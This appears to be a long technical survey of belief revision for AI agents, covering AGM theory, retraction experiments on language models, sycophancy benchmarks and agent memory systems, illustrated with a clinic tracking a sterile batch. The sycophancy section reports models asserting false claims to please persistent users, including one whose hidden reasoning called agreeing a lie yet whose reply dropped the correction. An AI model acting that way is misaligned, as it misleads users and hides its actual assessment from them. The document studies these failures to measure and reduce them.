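
Suppose m is the most entrenched belief because there is a signed dispatch note, followed by r, which years of deliveries support, and then v. The agent derives w from all three, so w is only as entrenched as v, the weakest. "w or m" follows from m alone and is as entrenched as m, which makes it more entrenched than w, so the agent keeps m. It keeps r for the same reason. It gives up v because "w or v" is no more entrenched than v, and therefore no more entrenched than w.

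By the Levi identity, the agent revises its beliefs by first retracting w and then adding not-w. It still holds m and r, which together with not-w imply that the vans did not run normally. The agent therefore goes from believing v to denying it, and might complain to the courier. If the maker had signed the note and left the crate on the dock, the agent would have blamed the wrong firm despite following every rule.

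If the porter had said only that the crate *might* not have come, the agent should have retracted w without denying anything. In *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Belardinelli and Zhang (2026) argue that plausibility models, a popular way of modelling belief change, handle such remarks badly. These models rank possible situations by plausibility, and an agent believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. In the paper's example, Alice believes that she locked her office, and Bob tells her that the door might be open. She should suspend judgement without forming any new belief about the world, and the paper shows that, in a precise sense, plausibility models can't represent this. In Belardinelli and Zhang's own model, Bob's remark adds situations in which she didn't lock the office to those that Alice considers possible. This operation breaks many AGM postulates. They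 expected this because the operation also covers beliefs about beliefs, which can become true or false when the agent changes its mind.

### The recovery postulate

Recovery has drawn more criticism than any other postulate for contraction. In a well-known counterexample that Sven Ove Hansson published in 1991, someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then explains that the book is a novel, so the reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child. Later the reader learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. By recovery, the reader must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter, although the novel was the only evidence for either.

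The problem comes from conditional sentences that nobody has thought about. "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a son" follows logically from "Cleopatra had a son", so it is in K. Removing this conditional would not help to give up "Cleopatra had a child", so a method that gives up as little as possible keeps it. When "Cleopatra had a child" is added back, the two sentences together imply "Cleopatra had a son" again.

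The clinic's agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it learns from the forged certificate that the maker sterilised batch 7 with steam. It later retracts the claim that the maker sterilised the batch, and then the factory confirms that someone there did sterilise it. Under recovery, the agent would again believe that the maker used steam, even though that belief came from the forged certificate.

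A *belief base* avoids this. It is a finite list of the claims the agent accepted directly, and any other claim counts as a belief only while it follows from the list. The reader's base contains "a son" and "a daughter". Retracting "a child" removes both, and the conditional goes with them because it was never on the list. Adding "a child" back then restores only that claim. In their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) report that logicians have also proposed contractions without recovery for full belief sets. No weaker postulate has gained wide acceptance as a replacement for recovery.

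A belief base handles the batch 7 example much as Doyle's system does. If it contains C, T and the rules that lead from each to B, the agent can delete C and still derive B from T. But the result depends on how the agent divides its claims. If it stores "batch 7 is sterile" and "batch 7 arrived on Tuesday" separately, it can retract the first and keep the second, but if it stores them as one sentence, it has to remove both. An agent that writes long summaries into its memory will therefore lose more than it needs to whenever part of a summary proves false.

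### Beliefs whose reasons nobody remembers

Doyle's system and AGM differ in how they treat a belief that has lost its reasons but conflicts with nothing. The philosopher Gilbert Harman described the dispute in his 1986 book *Change in View*. On a *foundations* theory, one should hold a belief only while one has a satisfactory reason for it. A *coherence* theory lets one keep a belief without a reason, until it fits badly with one's other beliefs or one has a special reason to doubt it.

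Harman favoured coherence. Most people who believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia can't remember how they learned it, and under a strict foundations theory they should stop believing it. People also have limited memories, so it makes sense for them to store conclusions and let the reasons go. Harman did think that people should give up a belief if they come to believe their reasons for it were bad, but not merely because they have forgotten those reasons.

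That rule has a gap, because someone who has forgotten why they believe something won't notice when the reason fails. In a 1975 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants received invented scores on a test of judgement. The experimenters then told them that the scores were invented, but those given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low ones. Harman argued that these people no longer connect the belief with the evidence for it. Researchers have since tested whether language models likewise keep relying on a claim after a user withdraws it.

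Gärdenfors also defended the coherence approach in a 1990 essay. He argued that keeping track of every reason takes too much work, that people don't do it, and that the reasons can sometimes be reconstructed from the entrenchment ranking. Doyle replied in 1992 that the two approaches were closer than their supporters thought, since a system that records reasons also keeps its changes to a minimum. He added that a ranking detailed enough to recover the reasons would take at least as much work to update as the reasons themselves.

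The argument from limited memory is weaker for an agent with a database, which can store a link from B to C in a few bytes and so has little reason to lose it. The argument is stronger for claims that the model recalls from its weights, because the weights don't record where those claims came from. If the agent dropped every such claim, it could not even rely on its knowledge of what a certificate is.

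A missing reason is also different from a discredited one. If the agent finds "this dealer is reliable" in its memory with no source, the missing source is not evidence that the dealer is unreliable. The agent could keep relying on the claim for small orders and check it before a large or dangerous one.

### From theory to a working agent

AGM's belief sets contain every consequence of every belief, so they are infinite and no program can store them. Almeida and Casals describe AGM operations as co-NP-complete in general even with a finite representation, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Programs can approximate the operations, but may then lose the theory's guarantees. The theory also assumes an entrenchment ranking or selection function, with little guidance on how to get one from users or data.

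AGM revision poses a more immediate problem for the clinic because it always accepts the latest input, however entrenched the beliefs it contradicts. Once accepted, the input has no special protection against the next one. If a laboratory reports on Monday that batch 7 is contaminated and a forged certificate clearing it arrives on Tuesday, the agent has to believe the certificate. *Non-prioritized* revision lets the agent first weigh a new claim against its old beliefs, and then accept all, part or none of it.

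The original postulates also do not determine how the ranking should change after a revision, which an agent needs to know if it may have to revise its beliefs again. Almeida and Casals list several proposals. *Conservative* revision makes the smallest change to the ranking that accepts the new claim. *Moderate* revision ranks every situation in which the claim is true above every situation in which it is false. *Radical* revision makes the claim permanent, so an agent that used it on the forged certificate could never correct the mistake.

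Almeida and Casals think the theory of belief bases is now mature enough for developers to build it into real agents. They also expect useful lessons from the programs of the 1970s and 1980s, whose designers had to work with little memory and update beliefs step by step. Their survey provides groundwork for building such agents but leaves the algorithms to later papers.

### BeliefBank: coherence applied to a language model

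In 2021, Kassner and colleagues applied a coherence method to a language model in a system called BeliefBank. Its labelled sentences were answers about 85 animals and plants from Macaw, a question-answering model, and the strength of each was Macaw's confidence in it. The system also had 2,612 weighted rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish". It did not record why Macaw gave any answer.

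A program called a *constraint solver* then flipped labels to make this total as small as possible:

λ × (confidence in the changed answers) + (weights of the broken rules)

The number λ sets how much weight the model's answers get relative to the rules. In one case the model answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose that λ is 1, that the model's confidence is 0.9 in "plant" and "tree" and 0.8 in "vertebrate", and that each rule has weight 1. Keeping all three answers breaks the rule that no plant is a vertebrate, for a penalty of 1. Changing "plant" adds a penalty of 0.9 and also breaks the rule that trees are plants, for a total of 1.9. Changing "vertebrate" has a penalty of only 0.8, so the solver changes that answer, as it did in the experiment.

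The solver raised the model's F1 score from 69.3 to 85.8, and about 95% of the applicable rules then held. The score reached 86.6 when the system also included relevant earlier answers with new questions. In another trial, a person corrected the wrong beliefs, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. This raised the final F1 score and consistency by two points each, beyond the direct effect of the corrections.

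The conditions suited the method because Macaw accepted far too many statements as true. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only 54% of the statements it accepted were true. One of the false ones was that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules that forbid certain combinations of answers are good at catching this kind of error. Kassner and colleagues also used the same rules to derive most of the correct answers for grading, so an answer consistent with the rules was more likely to be marked correct.

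The solver's mistakes show a weakness of choosing beliefs for their coherence without considering the reasons for them. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat" because many weak links between rats and cats, such as catching mice and having tails, outweighed the one correct belief. In the same way, copies of one forged certificate in the clinic's memory could falsely corroborate each other and outweigh a laboratory's report.

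Later systems removed the need to write the rules by hand. In 2022, Eric Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford used a second language model to assess which answers were compatible, and again used a solver to choose among them. In 2023, Kassner and colleagues had a model generate its own reasons for and against each answer before the solver resolved the conflicts. The method raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. Recent memory systems such as MemTX instead follow recorded links between claims, as Doyle's system did.

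## Retracting a claim within a conversation

Memory systems such as MemTX can deactivate a record and whatever it supports. A conversation is harder to correct because it contains only text. Suppose the clinic's agent has read that the certificate for batch 7 is valid and that the laboratory passed the batch, and has told a nurse that the batch is sterile. The nurse replies, "Disregard the certificate." The sentence about the certificate and the agent's answer both stay in the context window, and the model can draw on them in its next reply. To answer well, it has to ignore the certificate, set its earlier answer aside and work out whether the laboratory's pass is enough to conclude that the batch is sterile. A truth maintenance system takes these steps by design, but a language model may skip any of them.

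Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, note that a model's earlier hallucinations may influence what it writes later. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested the effect of removing false text from the conversation. Several agents were scheduling a meeting through a shared message board, and hostile agents kept posting the false claim that one participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted this claim and repeated the question. With the whole conversation in place, 58% of the answers were false and 18% were correct. After the researchers removed the repeated false claims, 2% were false and 80% were correct.

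Deleting text is therefore a good way to retract a claim if the agent's software can find every copy. Most of the false answers had support from more than one message, so deleting only one would often have left another that supported the error. But a user's correction normally adds a message and leaves the earlier ones in place.

### Withdrawing one of several reasons

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested how models handle such a message. In the first stage, a model reads some evidence and answers a question. In the second, a new message withdraws part of the evidence and repeats the question, while the earlier text and the model's own answer stay in the conversation. If E₀ is the original evidence and R the withdrawn part, the right answer is now whatever follows from

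E₁ = E₀ \ R

which means E₀ without R. The message retracts R without denying it.

In the simplest dataset, SimplePriority, the model must choose the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority, so the model should choose B. The next message withdraws the statement that B has priority. B is still the right choice because B has the highest score. In a second version, A and B swap scores, so the retraction changes the right choice from B to A.

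The other three datasets adapt existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model works out where someone is from reports of their movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it judges whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. Each dataset includes cases in which the answer should stay the same and cases in which it should change. Park and colleagues ran ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, first asking for the answer alone and then allowing a brief written explanation before it. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

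| Dataset | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | The same, with explanation | Answer should change | The same, with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimplePriority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The 93.1% on SimplePriority is less impressive than it looks, because a model could get every changing case right by wrongly excluding B altogether, instead of withdrawing only B's priority. It would then choose A in both versions and get every preserving case wrong. OLMo-3-7B came very close to this, with 98.9% on changing cases and 0.2% on preserving cases. On the two logic datasets, a model could get the same result by answering "unknown" after any withdrawal. Some models may therefore give up a conclusion that the withdrawn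 premise never supported. In Park and colleagues' illustration of FOLIO, this would mean giving up the conclusion that Milo, a cat, is an animal after the premise that Anna is a teacher is withdrawn.

Individual models also varied widely around these averages. Without an explanation, Qwen3-32B kept the right answer in 97.8% of the preserving cases on SimplePriority, and Llama-3.1-8B in 91.1%, but Qwen3-14B did so in only 17.1%. With an explanation, Qwen3-14B reached 97.5%. Two older 7B models, OLMo-2 and Mistral, stayed below 14% even with an explanation, while the other eight averaged about 90%. Brief reasoning therefore solves most of the problem on SimplePriority for most of the models, but it helps less with logic. Qwen3-32B answered 82.2% of the FOLIO questions correctly before the withdrawal, but only 62.6% of the preserving cases afterwards, even with an explanation.

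The models' explanations show some of their mistakes. In one case, S had priority and the highest score, 837. After the withdrawal, two Gemma models dropped S from the comparison and chose X because it had "the highest score at 774". In a ProofWriter case where the answer should have become "unknown", Qwen3-32B correctly wrote that the statement could not be derived, but then answered "false". The clinic's agent would make the same mistake if it reported that batch 7 was contaminated after losing its evidence that the batch was sterile. Park and colleagues chose these examples because many models failed on them, so the examples don't show how common each mistake is.

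The models' earlier answers do not seem to be the main cause. Park and colleagues blocked attention from the last position of the input, where the model starts its reply, to the earlier answer. On SimplePriority, this raised accuracy in preserving cases by only 0.9 percentage points, whereas blocking attention to the evidence lowered it by 12.3 points. The experiment is not decisive, because information about the answer could still reach the reply through other positions.

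Earlier tests could not reveal this failure. *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced Belief-R, which tests whether a model correctly keeps or updates a conclusion when given new premises, but never withdraws any. According to Park and colleagues, two later benchmarks, ReviseQA and DeltaLogic, do remove premises, but only in ways that change the right answer. A model that abandons its conclusion after every removal would do well on those cases.

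If the clinic wrongly drops the belief that batch 7 is sterile, this usually causes only a delay, but wrongly keeping the belief could harm a patient. On SimplePriority and FOLIO, the models mostly made the safer error of dropping a belief they should have kept. On bAbI, without an explanation, they were worse at changing an answer than at keeping one.

### Instructions and training

Telling a model to reconsider helps only a little. Park and colleagues tried 13 instructions on five of the models. Instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy in preserving cases by an average of 3.2 points across the four datasets, while general requests to be careful raised it by 1.4 points. On SimplePriority the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points respectively, so most of the benefit there may come from any request to be careful. On FOLIO both kinds of instruction slightly lowered accuracy.

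Fine-tuning on the right answers worked much better. After training on SimplePriority, all five models scored at least 98.8% on both kinds of case. Training on bAbI, FOLIO or ProofWriter raised accuracy in that dataset's preserving cases by 31.5, 36.1 and 53.2 points respectively. But the models trained on SimplePriority gained only 2 to 6 points in preserving cases on the other three datasets, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 16.4% to 5.6% on FOLIO. One possible reason is that SimplePriority always withdraws the priority, so a model can get every case right by learning to choose the highest score in the second stage, without learning anything about evidence.

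The FOLIO figures are also based on less material than they seem to be. Park and colleagues made the 500 pairs of test cases from 24 originals by renaming people and things, reordering premises and negating conclusions.

### Admitting a mistake unprompted

In these tests a user tells the model that something has changed. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, instead studied whether a model takes back a false answer that nobody has questioned. They count a model as retracting when it immediately acknowledges that its answer is wrong, which is closer to denying a claim than to ceasing to hold it.

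In one study, researchers asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and collected wrong answers, such as Hillary Clinton. They kept an answer only if the model contradicted it when asked directly, for example about where Clinton was born. Then they put the wrong answer back into the model's reply and let the model continue writing. The models took back between 1.5% and 26% of these answers, depending on the model and the type of question. When they took an answer back, they were right to do so in 77% to 99% of cases.

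To find out why models so rarely retracted their wrong answers, Yang and Jia trained a truth probe on answers to unrelated quiz questions. The probe was poor at predicting which of the models' own answers were correct, but much better at predicting which ones the models would retract. This suggests that the models believed their wrong answers while writing them, even though they could recall facts that contradicted those answers.

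The researchers then changed the internal state at the last word of the answer, as in the steering experiments of Ferrando and colleagues. Pushing it towards disbelief made the models retract more than 70% of answers, including correct ones, while pushing it towards belief made them retract almost none. The signal therefore influences whether a model retracts, but increasing disbelief helps only if it is limited to incorrect answers.

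Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after its answer. On questions like the one about politicians, Llama-3.1-8B normally stopped straight after its answer in 74% of cases, leaving no room for a retraction, but in only 0.2% with the push towards disbelief. Adding the word "is" after the answer, so that the model had to continue, raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57%. Adding "is" had no such effect on questions about celebrities' children.

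Fine-tuning raised the figure to 85% on the first type of question and from 15% to 90% on the second. After fine-tuning, the original probe also predicted correctness better, so the training seems to have changed what the model believed as it answered, not just its wording. Yang and Jia left out models that reason at length, which often interrupt themselves with a phrase like "Wait, no". The low rates they found probably don't apply to such models.

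### Giving up a true claim under pressure

Models that seldom correct themselves unprompted may still back down when a user objects. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, meaning that a model goes along with a user's views at the expense of the truth. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to play a user who never gives up a false belief. It argued with each tested model about 100 questions based on false assumptions, in conversations of up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro explained that the sensors detect metal and still disagreed with the user at turn 9, but agreed at turn 12.

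A model "collapses" when it asserts the false claim in its own voice as a general truth, so a polite partial concession doesn't count. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each commercial model had collapsed by a given turn:

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 |
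| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which the model never stated the correct fact. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the replies, including its own, and agreed with a human on 86% of a sample from these conversations.

The simulated user had to bring a new argument each turn, so the table doesn't show the effect of repetition alone. When Tang and colleagues used a fixed script instead, DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the questions by turn 5, compared with 50% when the user brought new arguments. Repeating an opinion still seems to have some effect. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on questions they demonstrably could answer, and a wrong opinion stated over several rounds changed more answers than one stated once.

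A model that collapses may not have lost the correct belief. Tang and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write before they reply, and found the correct fact still there in 83% of the collapses they could check for Gemini and DeepSeek, and in 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the traffic light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models choose to please the user. This conversation fits that conclusion well, but the percentages are weaker evidence because a model can mention a fact in its reasoning without still accepting it. Either way, an engineer who sees the agent abandon a claim should not assume that it will act as if the claim were false.

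Resistance alone is also a poor target. In SYCON Bench, an earlier test, the user never gives a good reason. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the test therefore gives the same score to a model that rightly holds firm and one that would ignore good reasons too. The same objection applies to SPINE, because its user is always wrong. An agent trained only to resist could ignore the nurse who reports that the certificate is forged.

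Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, avoided this problem by using arithmetic questions on which the model's first answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They compared each conversation with and without one added line of disagreement. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. It usually redid the calculation, and most of its changed answers came in replies where it did. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, mostly without any visible calculation. Counting only changed answers would make both models look overly compliant, although Sonnet 4.6 was mostly correcting itself.

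### Whether the strongest models do better

Neither Park and colleagues nor the studies of user pressure tested withdrawn evidence on a closed model, so it is unclear how models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would respond to the nurse. They would probably do well on SimplePriority, since Qwen3-32B already gets nearly all of it right and newer models can reason for much longer than Park and colleagues allowed. The FOLIO results are a reason for more caution, because a model that handled the simple task almost perfectly still dropped many conclusions it should have kept on FOLIO.

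Huang and Zhang's tests of pressure included a newer closed model, Claude Opus 5, whose verdicts on short moral stories did not change in response to an opposing opinion or a mild challenge. But on those stories they measured only whether a verdict changed, not whether it was correct. Each test also used a single line of disagreement, with no evidence withdrawn. The results therefore don't show whether a model would reconsider when it should.

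The withdrawals in Park and colleagues' study were also unusually clear, because each message specified exactly what to disregard. An agent that learns the incubator was broken has to work out which claims that affects. In a long task, the agent may also have drawn many conclusions from the withdrawn claim, or stored some of those conclusions for later sessions.

Before relying on its own model, the clinic could test it by giving the agent a file with both the certificate and the laboratory's pass, then withdrawing one, the other or both. Some tests could withdraw the evidence explicitly, and others could report news that undermines it, like the broken incubator. The agent should drop its belief only when it has lost both pieces of evidence, and even then it should not declare the batch contaminated. If the agent fails, the software could rebuild the conversation without the withdrawn text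 and the answers based on it, then ask again.

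## Carrying a retraction through an agent's memory

Suppose the clinic's agent reads a laboratory report in March stating that batch 7 passed and that the laboratory incubated the samples in unit 4. The agent stores two records, one that the batch passed and one that the surgical kit made from it may be shipped. In April a technician mentions, in a message about something else, that unit 4 had been running cold since February. In May a hospital orders the kit. The agent searches its memory for the kit and finds the record that it may be shipped, which was reasonable in March. The technician's message mentions neither the batch nor the kit, so the search probably won't return it.

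The main difficulty in retracting a claim from an agent's memory is finding the conclusions that depend on it. When an agent draws a conclusion, it can usually see the claims that support it. If one of those claims is found to be false, the agent learns this later, often from a correction that identifies only the false claim.

### Tether and FALLOUT

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built FALLOUT, a benchmark for this problem, and Tether, a memory system that addresses it. In one FALLOUT history, a user asks an assistant to verify a software library, grouse v2. The user pastes a build log showing that the library uses a model, aspen v3, whose signature depends on a key, onyx v4. All three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user relays a notice that onyx v4 is no longer valid, and six sessions after that, asks the assistant to publish grouse v2. An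 agent whose memory was a plain list of facts published the library without checking.

A more capable model would not solve this, because if the search returns the same records whether or not the key has failed, the agent can only check the library again or guess. Retrieving more records helps somewhat, but even when the agent could see the entire store, it published 25% of the items with an upstream failure.

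Tether adds one field to a list of facts and one step to reading it:

1. After each session, a language model receives the transcript and about ten stored records, and writes new records of one sentence each. When it records the result of a check, it also lists the exact versions on which that result rests, in a field called "derived_from".
2. Before the agent sees any retrieved records, a program follows these links through the whole store. It withdraws a passing result if anything the result rests on, directly or indirectly, has a failed or unsettled result, or exists in a newer version.
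3. The agent sees a withdrawn result as "unsettled". The stored record doesn't change, and the program works out the withdrawals afresh at every reading.

Tether marks a withdrawn result as unsettled rather than false, which retracts the claim without denying it. It does this because the evidence for a withdrawal is weaker than the evidence for a failure. A part can have a newer version without the old one being defective, and the language model may have recorded a link that doesn't exist. An agent that reads "unsettled" runs one check to find out, but if it read "false", it might hold back a good library without checking.

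Recalculating withdrawals at each reading was also safer than saving them. When Wang and colleagues saved them in the records, the model that wrote later records sometimes changed a withdrawn result back to a pass, and the share of failing downstream items that the agent published rose from 0.3% to 2.0%.

### What each memory let through

In the main FALLOUT test, a user asked the agent to publish 2,903 items across 60 simulated worlds from software, research and manufacturing. The agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and could check any item for a fee. A check showed whether the item currently passed, but not why. Its instructions were to rely on its memory where it could.

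Wang and colleagues also tested three existing memory systems. Mem0 extracts facts from each session and adds them to its store or uses them to update or delete similar ones. A-Mem saves each message as a note with keywords and links it to related notes. Graphiti, which is also the engine of a product called Zep, stores dated facts about pairs of things and marks a fact as invalid when a newer one contradicts it. A "global flush" ignores every pass recorded before the latest failure. The second column gives the share of failing items that the agent published when the failure lay upstream:

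| Memory | Failing items published | Checks per unaffected item | Checks per item overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (check everything) | 0% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 61.9% | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Global flush | 0.3% | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.15 | 0.63 |

With plain facts, the agent published 55% of failing items one step from the failure and 71% of those three or more steps away. With Tether, it published 4 of 1,364 failing items and needed 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. A global flush was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether, because it threw out good results along with bad ones.

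A-Mem and Graphiti look fairly safe in the table mainly because the agent didn't trust them and rechecked most items. When the agent was instructed to skip the check and publish whatever its memory showed as passing, it published 37% of the failing downstream items with A-Mem, 26% with Graphiti and 12% with Tether. These figures come from a harder version of the test, in which Tether also did worse.

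Graphiti's weakness follows from its design, which invalidates a fact only when new information contradicts it. A revoked key does not contradict the statement that a library passed, so Graphiti keeps that statement. Even for the items that failed, Graphiti invalidated only 90 of 184 earlier facts saying that they had passed. Each of its facts connects two things, and a notice that a key has failed often mentions only one. Mem0 often kept the old record of a pass when it stored the news of a failure.

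### Missing links

These results depend on the users in FALLOUT stating each dependency in the same message that asks for a check, which real users do less consistently. The agent with Tether published 9.4% of the failing downstream items when the dependencies arrived in a separate session before the check, and 22.1% when they arrived afterwards. Tether had recorded 84% of the links in the first condition and 66% in the second. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items where the chain of links was complete, and 40 of 81 where a link was missing.

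The writing model mostly missed links when it had not retrieved the relevant statement or when it had to update an existing record. When the dependency came before the result, the model recorded all 274 links whose statements were among the records it had retrieved, and none of the other 52. When the dependency came after the result, the model had to add it to the result's existing record, and often did not. Wang and colleagues point out that storing links with the dependencies instead of the results would avoid this second problem.

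How well Tether works also depends on the quality of the model. It worked about as well with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as with gpt-6-luna. With the small model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, however, the agent published 30% of the failing downstream items. That model failed to record 22% of the failures that users mentioned in passing, and it missed some links.

A test with real security notices for libraries in the programming language Go had a similar result. When the user forwarded a notice and asked the agent to check the affected versions, the agent published none of the failing downstream items with Tether and 62% with plain facts. When the user only mentioned the notice in passing, most of the affected versions stayed marked as passing in both memories, and the agent published about two thirds of those versions. It still published nothing downstream with Tether, but only because a newer version on record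 had already triggered the withdrawals. Without that rule, it would have published 54%.

None of this tests unstated dependencies. The laboratory report in the clinic's memory happened to mention unit 4. If the laboratory had reported only that the batch passed, Tether would have had no recorded link between the batch and the incubator to follow.

Longer chains make missing links more costly. If each link is missing with probability p, a chain of d links is broken with probability

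1 − (1 − p)^d

If each link has a 1% chance of being missing, a chain of three links is broken about 3% of the time. In experiments with another system, MemoRepair, deleting 1% of the links left 17.7% of the affected records in use. The same calculation gives that figure for a chain of about 19 links, so a memory in which conclusions build on many earlier ones needs a nearly perfect record of the links between them.

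### Changes that nobody announces

In FALLOUT, the agent usually learns of the failure from somebody's report or by checking. But people also mention changes without saying what those changes affect. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it outright. The two remarks are far apart in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens.

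The scenarios contain two kinds of conflict. In a Type I conflict, the earlier and later remarks are about the same thing. For example, a user who has said they live in Seattle later talks about getting the utilities connected in a new Portland flat. In a Type II conflict, the later remark is about something else, but its consequences undermine the earlier one. For example, a user who has said they cycle to work every day says months later that they have broken a leg.

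Each scenario comes with three questions:

- State resolution: does the user still cycle to work?
- Premise resistance: since the user rides a bike every day, can you make a maintenance plan?
- Policy adaptation: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with Type I before the slash and Type II after it. LightMem, Mem0 and CUPMEM are memory systems that ran on GPT-4o mini:

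| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
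| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The low scores for premise resistance are the most worrying. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always recognised a Type I change when asked about it directly, but it usually accepted the old claim when a question presupposed it. If a nurse at the clinic asks "Since batch 7 is sterile, which kits can we make from it?", the agent may list kits, even though it would have answered correctly if she had asked whether the batch was still sterile.

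Adding a memory system to GPT-4o mini often made no difference or made it worse. Mem0, Zep and A-Mem all scored below the model on its own. LightMem did better, but Chao and colleagues found that it answered 99% of premise questions wrong even when it had retrieved the new remark. When a new remark arrived, LightMem found the corresponding old record among its top three matches about 60% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of those records as needing an update.

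Some of the "correct" answers rest on fairly bold inferences. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat, and the system is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives there, but the user could be on holiday. It would be reasonable for an agent to stop assuming the user lives in Portland and ask, but recording a move to the desert would go too far.

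### How CUPMEM updates its records

CUPMEM, a prototype by the same researchers, checks what each new remark changes when it arrives. It sorts memories into a fixed set of topics, such as health and commuting, and searches the relevant topic and any others the change might affect. A language model then keeps each old record, marks it stale, replaces it or marks the current state as unknown. When a user asks a question, CUPMEM answers only from the records that are still active and blocks premises that rely on stale ones.

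This raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting false premises. On everyday requests that didn't mention the change, CUPMEM scored 32% and 43%, below Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent may therefore not adapt its advice even when a record is correctly marked stale.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores for Type II conflicts in a different setup. It turns the scenarios into episodes in which one agent leaves a team, four others change the shared records, and the first agent returns with its old memories. Its program, also called TRACE, lists later events that might undermine each old memory, then has a model examine each pair. The program raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 70.3% to 88.8% and Qwen3.5-122B's from 28.3% to 52.3%. On a smaller set of episodes with Qwen, CUPMEM scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%,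 but CUPMEM used about two million tokens per episode, four times as many as TRACE. These scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, and neither paper tested the strongest models now available.

TRACE brought no consistent gain on Memora, a benchmark in which the new information explicitly replaces the old. This is unsurprising, since an ordinary store can handle explicit replacements. CUPMEM and TRACE are useful when nobody has recorded the connection between new and old information and a model has to infer it. Following Tether's recorded links takes much less computation, but Tether misses any connection that hasn't been recorded.

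### Marking old records instead of overwriting them

When an agent detects an outdated record, it can overwrite the record or keep it and mark it as outdated. Either way, it first has to identify that the old and new statements describe the same fact, so *StaleBench* (2026) treats this as a separate step.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, argue for keeping the record. Suppose the clinic's agent has stored a maker's price of £40 per box, and the price rises to £55. PACMI, a system with the same lead author as Tether, would give related records one of four states. It then adjusts how highly each record ranks in a search about the present:

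| State | Example | Adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active | The maker delivers on Tuesdays | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | This maker is the cheapest | +0.04 |
| Historical only | The decision to order from this maker | −0.10 |
| Superseded | A box costs £40 | −0.22 |

The change spreads along two types of link. A claim that the old record supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used such a claim becomes "historical only". If two paths give a record different states, PACMI keeps the state that is lower in the table. For a question about the past, it ranks superseded and historical records higher, so the agent can still report what a box cost in March.

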